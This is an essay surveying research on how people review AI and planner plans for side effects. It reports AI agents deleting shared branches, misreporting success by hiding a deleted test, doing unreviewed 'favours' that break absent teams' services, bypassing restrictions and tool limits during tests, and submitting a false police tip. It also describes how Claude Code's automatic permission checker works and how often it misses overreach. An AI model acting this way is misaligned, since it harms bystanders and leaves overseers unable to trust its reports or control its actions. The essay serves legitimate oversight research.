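Eifler recruited people online to plan deliveries by truck, a family's afternoon and a Mars rover's work. Each scenario had 13 or 14 goals that the planner couldn't achieve together. Each goal was worth points, and participants earned a bonus of up to £2.50 for a high total. The planner and the explanations didn't take the points into account, so participants had to find the best combination themselves. Half of them could ask why a plan didn't achieve a goal, and the other half could only request plans. Each group had 50 people per scenario, except in one case, where it had 70.

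| Scenario | Source of the conflicts | Advantage of the group with explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deliveries | fuel | significant from 15 minutes onwards |
| Family afternoon | opening times, pick-up times, space in the car | significant throughout |
| Mars rover | energy and time windows | not significant |

The group with explanations typically asked roughly one question per plan and rated the explanations about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness. However, Eifler excluded anyone in this group who never asked a question. Together with exclusions for failing to complete the study properly, this removed 31 of the group's 139 people, compared with 5 of 92 in the other group. Those who remained in the group with explanations may have been more motivated, which could explain part of its advantage.

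The study tested whether people could balance goals that were on a list. Some goals were about leaving things alone, such as keeping one of the trucks away from the supermarket. Participants did not have to notice harms that were missing from the list.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) replaces the menu of questions with a chat. A language model translates the person's question into one of six types and phrases the answer in ordinary language, while a classical planner works out the conflicts. Besides asking "why not", people can ask how to make a goal possible, and the program lists the smallest sets of other goals they could drop to achieve it.

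The researchers gave 131 people 15 minutes to plan a family afternoon with 19 goals and 224 conflicts. They switched off the option to add new goals in one's own words so that everyone would work on the same task. The chat group averaged 20.8 out of 27 and the menu group averaged 20.5. The difference was not significant, but the chat group found its explanations more helpful. The researchers also checked 100 of the chat questions and found that the language model had interpreted 91 correctly.

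### One alternative plan, or several

A simpler way to answer a question is to show another plan. The method in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) adds the person's suggestion to the model as a restriction, plans again and compares the two plans. Eifler objects that some of the differences may be specific to that one alternative. In the example with the rug, the new plan might push the box around the rug and leave the plants unwatered. The person could conclude that sparing the rug means not watering the plants, when not moving the box would also work.

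If no plan fits the suggestion, there is nothing to compare, so *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) simplifies the model and looks for a step that the suggestion requires but the planner can't achieve, such as carrying three passengers when new city regulations forbid it.

The planner can also offer several plans and let the person choose one. Klassen and colleagues list this as a way to avoid side effects, citing 2012 work by Nguyen and others on users whose preferences are unknown or only partly known. The person doesn't have to put a preference into words, but has to read every plan.

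The plans can look varied and still do the same damage. Suppose a program measures the difference between two plans by the share of actions that they don't have in common. It offers three plans, in which the robot pushes the box through the passage, the lounge or the garden. No two of them share an action, so the set gets the highest possible score for variety, but pushing scratches the floor on every route. Including a plan in which the robot lifts the box would not raise the score, so the program may leave it out. Choosing plans at random wouldn't reliably help either. If nine out of ten possible plans scratch the floor, five randomly chosen plans will all scratch it 59% of the time.

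The program could instead compare the features that each plan changes. This would distinguish lifting from pushing only if the model has a feature for scratches.

### PlanCritic

People can also say what they dislike about a plan and let a program look for a better one. Burns, Hughes and Sycara (2024), in *PlanCritic*, built a system that does this in four steps:

1. The language model GPT-4 restates the person's preference in terms of the objects in the planner's model. For example, "Don't remove any underwater debris" becomes two requirements, each saying that a particular piece of debris must stay where it is.
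2. GPT-4 turns these into formal constraints on the plan.
3. A genetic algorithm makes many copies of the constraints and changes them at random. It may add, remove or negate a constraint, replace "always" with "sometime", swap one object for another, or combine parts of two sets.
4. A classical planner produces a plan for each set. A trained classifier estimates what share of the person's preferences the plan satisfies, and the algorithm uses this score to guide its search.

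The researchers tested the system on a simulated waterway, where the goal was to retrieve a ship from behind debris and tow it to a dock. Participants put six predefined preferences into their own words. The table compares the full system with a version that used GPT-4's first constraints unchanged.

| Preference | Attempts | Correct with GPT-4 only | Correct with the search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
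| Scout arrives before the debris vehicle | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Waypoint B becomes unrestricted | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Step 6 happens before step 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Remove all underwater debris | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove all underwater debris but no normal debris | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Nothing visits waypoint A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **20** | **11** | **15** |

The search corrected eight of GPT-4's nine failures but turned four of its eleven successes into failures. With so few attempts, the overall improvement could easily be due to chance. If the search were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as eight to four would occur about 39% of the time.

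The two preferences about leaving something alone are the most relevant to side effects. For these, the search produced two correct plans out of six, while GPT-4 alone produced four. Burns and colleagues trace most of the spoiled plans to near misses, such as a plan that removes one of two pieces of debris. They had trained the classifier on randomly chosen constraints, so it had rarely seen plans that almost satisfied a preference. A person who relied on its score could approve a plan that does some of the damage they had asked the planner to avoid. The researchers planned to try other kinds of classifier and to let people give their preferences different weights.

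### Which side effects people can catch

If the person with the box and the plants forgets to mention the rug, the remaining two wishes no longer conflict. The planner reports that it can achieve both, and the robot crosses the rug. An explanation of conflicts can reveal a side effect only if the model has a feature for it and someone has listed avoiding it as a wish. PlanCritic has the same limits, since its constraints can refer only to what is in the model.

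The planner could help with the list. Klassen and colleagues suggest that a program could find the changes a plan would make to the modelled features and ask a person which of them are harmful. Eifler's method could then show what the person would have to give up to avoid the harmful ones. If a plan changes six features besides the goal, the person reviews six changes and the program tests at most 64 sets of wishes. The next plan may change other features, though, so the person would have to check again.

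People have to rely on their own knowledge to judge changes that the model can't represent. Grover, Sengupta and colleagues (2020) point out in *RADAR* that people may know things about a situation that the planner's model lacks, so in their system a fire chief builds the plan while the program checks it and makes suggestions. Someone who reads "push the box across the rug" can guess that the rug will get dirty even if the model has no feature for dirt, but they have to see that step. Eifler's interface showed a map and lists of the goals that the plan did and didn't achieve, and some participants asked to see the plan itself drawn or animated.

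## People reviewing the plans of language-model agents

Eifler's planner can work out which wishes conflict because its model lists everything each action changes. A language-model agent has no such list. It writes its plan as ordinary text and carries it out with software tools such as a command line, a web browser or a payment system.

### A plan made of text

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, describe a language-model agent as a policy

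π(*aₜ* | *sₜ*, *hₜ*),

which gives the probability of each action *a* at step *t*. Here *s* is what the agent can currently observe, such as the user's messages and the output of its tools, and *h* is everything it has accumulated so far, including earlier results and intermediate reasoning. The agent updates *h* after every action. A written plan is one more piece of text in *h*, so it influences the later actions without fixing them.

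Suppose a user asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a software project, and a remote branch is stored on a server that colleagues may share. If the plan were written in STRIPS, each action's delete list would show which branches it removes, and a program could check that list against a dont-disturb rule. But the agent's plan might contain only the line "delete unused branches", without specifying whether it means the user's own copies or the shared ones.

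Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's log of incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent listed the remote branches, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. In another case, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. In both cases the agent was trying to help but had not checked what the user meant.

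### Three points at which people can step in

A person can approve the plan, approve each action, or review the result.

| What the person reviews | When | What they see | What they can easily miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The plan | before the agent acts | steps in words | details that the agent fills in later |
| Each action | just before it runs | the exact command | effects that the command doesn't mention |
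| The result | after the agent finishes | changed files, often with a summary | damage elsewhere, which may be irreversible |

Approving a plan takes one judgement per task, while approving each action can take dozens or hundreds a day. Reviewing the result also takes only one judgement, but the agent usually writes the summary of what it did. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them. One agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, although it had deleted one that it failed to convert, and a user who read only the summary would not have known about the deletion.

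### Editing plans and checking actions

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested the first two kinds of review with 248 people. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much weaker than the models of 2026. It carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip to Japan. Three of its plans were correct and three had flaws.

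Some participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps. Some could check each action before it ran, and then accept, comment on or replace it. The table shows the averages over all six tasks.

| What people could do | People | Plan quality (1–5) | Correct results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 63 | 3.8 | 54% |
| Check actions | 64 | 3.8 | 53% |
| Edit the plan | 61 | 3.6 | 47% |
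| Both | 60 | 3.7 | 56% |

Editing made the plans slightly but significantly worse on average. The overall differences in correct results were not significant. People who took part in both stages reported a higher mental workload.

Everyone in the two groups that couldn't edit judged the same six plans, so their answers show how well people recognise a bad plan. On average, they trusted both the correct plans and the flawed ones about 87% of the time. Trusting a flawed plan wasn't always a mistake, though. With the flawed plan for paying a credit card bill, the agent still got the right result 78% of the time without any help.

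The currency plan is a clearer case. It put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so the agent always missed a transaction. A tutorial had explained this limit, yet between 80% and 89% of the people in these groups trusted the plan. In the groups that could edit, only 10% and 13% of people got a correct result.

People also made some correct plans worse. The agent set the alarms correctly 95% and 89% of the time when nobody could edit the plan, but 75% and 82% of the time when people could.

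Checking actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was correct but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. It raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23% among people who couldn't edit the plan, and from 3% to 22% among those who could. Reviewing the plan more carefully would not have caught this error, because it arose only during execution.

These results concern whether the agent did its task, not whether it damaged anything else. Side effects may be harder to spot. The participants could compare the plan with a description of the task, but such descriptions rarely mention what the agent should leave alone.

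### Hundreds of permission requests

By default, Claude Code used to ask users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. When the agent presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time.

This difference suggests, but doesn't prove, that people review plans more carefully than commands. Most commands are harmless, so even a careful person would approve nearly all of them. People may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, without seeing any danger in it.

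Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in showing that the product could safely interrupt people less often. But even if ordinary users were three times as careful, they would still approve more than half of such commands.

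Many users have already reduced the number of permission requests themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a request. Nearly all of them had rules that allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

### Favours that harm an absent team

Agents that work alongside each other can cause side effects by being helpful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) built small software projects that two agents share with several absent teams. Each agent has its own task and can change only the files it owns. If it needs a change to another file, it has to ask a reviewer, a simple program that approves only harmless changes.

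After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer stops responding. One agent now can't finish its task unless the second agent changes a file for it. The second agent owns the file and has permission to edit it, but gains nothing by helping and hasn't been told to help. Choudhury and colleagues call an unreviewed change of this kind a favour.

In one example, an agent needs to fetch 1,000 records at a time, but a shared setting limits everyone to 100, so it asks the setting's owner for help. The obvious way to help is to raise the shared limit, but that breaks a service belonging to an absent team. A careful owner would add a separate limit for the agent that asked. Every task of this type, called a trap task, has a harmless solution. The agents can't see the absent team's tests, so they get no warning when they choose the harmful one.

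Choudhury and colleagues tested four models, using the same model for both agents in each pair. The agents did at least one favour in 58.8% of the runs. On trap tasks, 43.7% of the favours did harm. In the main runs, the harmful share was at most 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but reached 75.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

The reviewer's earlier decisions still had an effect after it stopped responding. When the warm-up tasks were traps and the reviewer rejected the harmful requests, later favours were harmful less often for the three models with high rates. For GPT-6 Luna, the share of harmful favours fell from 49.7% to 25.0%. A few early rejections may therefore prevent harm beyond the two changes they block.

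The researchers then compared three ways of reducing the harm, using GPT-6 Luna on 200 trap tasks per condition. One was a penalty on the agents' score for harming an absent team, similar in purpose to the impact penalties for planners. The agents read about this penalty in text, though, and no algorithm calculated a policy that minimised it. The other two gave the agents feedback about errors in the absent teams' services. If errors had occurred, raw feedback listed all the files edited in the last round, while causal feedback identified the exact code that had caused them.

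| Condition | Favours | Harmful favours | Share harmful | Tasks completed by the agent needing help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 155 | 68 | 43.9% | 77.5% |
| Penalty | 141 | 34 | 24.1% | 70.5% |
| Raw feedback | 165 | 42 | 25.5% | 83.0% |
| Causal feedback | 174 | 36 | 20.7% | 83.5% |

Causal feedback led to the lowest share of harmful favours, but the penalty led to the lowest number, because the penalised agents did fewer favours. The difference of two harmful favours is too small to matter. The main advantage of causal feedback is that the agents completed more tasks with about the same amount of harm. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the penalised agents also received repeated feedback about harm.

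Feedback of either kind requires tests for the absent teams' services, and it arrives only after something has broken. The researchers also tried simple rules. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer reduced favours from 86% to 61% of tasks and left the harmful share at about 44%, because owners saw the requests and helped anyway. Telling them to edit only what their own task required stopped all favours, but the agent needing help never completed its task.

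Keeping the reviewer available worked best. In a separate comparison, favours fell from 54% of tasks to none, and the agent needing help completed 93% of its tasks instead of 54%. This suggests that agents bypass review mainly when they can't get one, although a human reviewer would be slower than this program and would sometimes be wrong.

Agents may behave differently in tests and in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in tests and in similar real situations where an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Harmful favours might therefore be less common in practice than in tests, though the study did not look at favours.

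### Real cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) records side effects outside simulations. The company found four kinds of unintended action: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to avoid a tool's limits. Some cases involved websites of US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

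According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved homicide, the model used a police tip form to report having seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

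The police system marked the 18 July tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Rijo (2026) reported the company's response in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*.

The instructions failed in the same way as an incomplete set of dont-disturb rules, because their author had thought of several harmful actions but missed one. A person approving each action might have noticed the form, but this test was automated. Cutting off web access prevents all such harm without anyone having to list it, but it also rules out any test that needs the live web.

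### Why a correct warning can make things worse

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox* that stopping an agent often doesn't help, even when a reviewer can tell that it is about to fail. They trained a small language model as a critic that predicts whether an agent's run will fail. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, the critic rated the step from the failing run as riskier about 94% of the time. When the critic predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning.

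An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also disrupt one that would have succeeded. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own, *r* the share of these failures that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it disrupts. Then

change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*,

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *d* / (*r* + *d*).

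In a pilot with simulated household tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time. With *r* at about 12% and *d* at about 56%, the threshold is about 82%. The table shows the expected results for 100 tasks at these rates, and for a hypothetical agent with the same *r* and *d* that fails only 40% of the time.

| Failures without intervention | Rescued | Disrupted | Net change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
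| 89 | 10.7 | 6.2 | +4.5 |
| 40 | 4.8 | 33.6 | −28.8 |

The full experiments showed the same pattern. On 202 household tasks, warnings raised one model's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. On a question-answering benchmark, where agents usually succeed, the best version of the intervention reduced another model's success rate from 64% to 38.5%. Vasudev and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how badly some agents handle corrections. They estimate that even a perfect critic would add only 4 to 8 percentage points.

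Some of the measured disruption may be due to chance, since an agent can succeed at a task once and fail it the next time without any intervention. The study also tested only an automatic critic, which did not explain what was wrong. People who interrupt an agent could derail it too, but they can explain the problem.

The formula measures only whether the agent completes its task, so it has to be changed before it can apply to side effects. If an agent tidies a project by deleting a colleague's branch, that counts as a success, and a reviewer who stops it counts as having disrupted one. Judging whether such reviews are worthwhile would require counting completed tasks that cause harm as failures from the start.

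### Leaving the checking to a program

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission requests with an automatic checker. The checker allows routine actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project. A language model checks the rest against more than twenty rules on things like destroying data or affecting other people's work. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might sway it toward a bad decision. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way to do the task, and it can also ask the user for permission. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval.

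Anthropic gave the checker the same dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers had seen. The reported totals imply these results:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The checker blocked 89% of the commands. Having the tester review every command as well would have stopped only six more. So for clearly dangerous commands in long sessions, a person who approves every action adds very little to the checker.

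Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

The checker did less well on subtler cases. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The checker works in two stages, and the figures show a trade-off between missed dangers and needless blocks:

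| | Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 | Real overreach missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quick first stage only | 850 | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 40 | 17% |

The second stage re-examines everything the first stage flags. It removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some actions the first stage had rightly flagged. A company could instead have a person review everything the first stage flags. For 10,000 harmless actions, that person would make 850 judgements, far fewer than if they had to approve every action. It is unclear whether people would judge these cases well, since most would be false alarms.

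According to Anthropic, a needless block usually sets the agent back by one retry. Vasudev and colleagues' results suggest that some agents would recover less easily, so the setback has to be measured for each model.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the checker treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried changing the checker's instructions to correct this, but found no revision whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

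A better understanding of commands can't fully settle whether a user has agreed to something, because that depends on the user. Users can make their agreement clearer when they approve the plan. For example, a user who adds "delete only the branches on my own computer" gives the checker a boundary to apply to every later command. The user then makes one judgement instead of hundreds, but has to think of the shared branches in advance.
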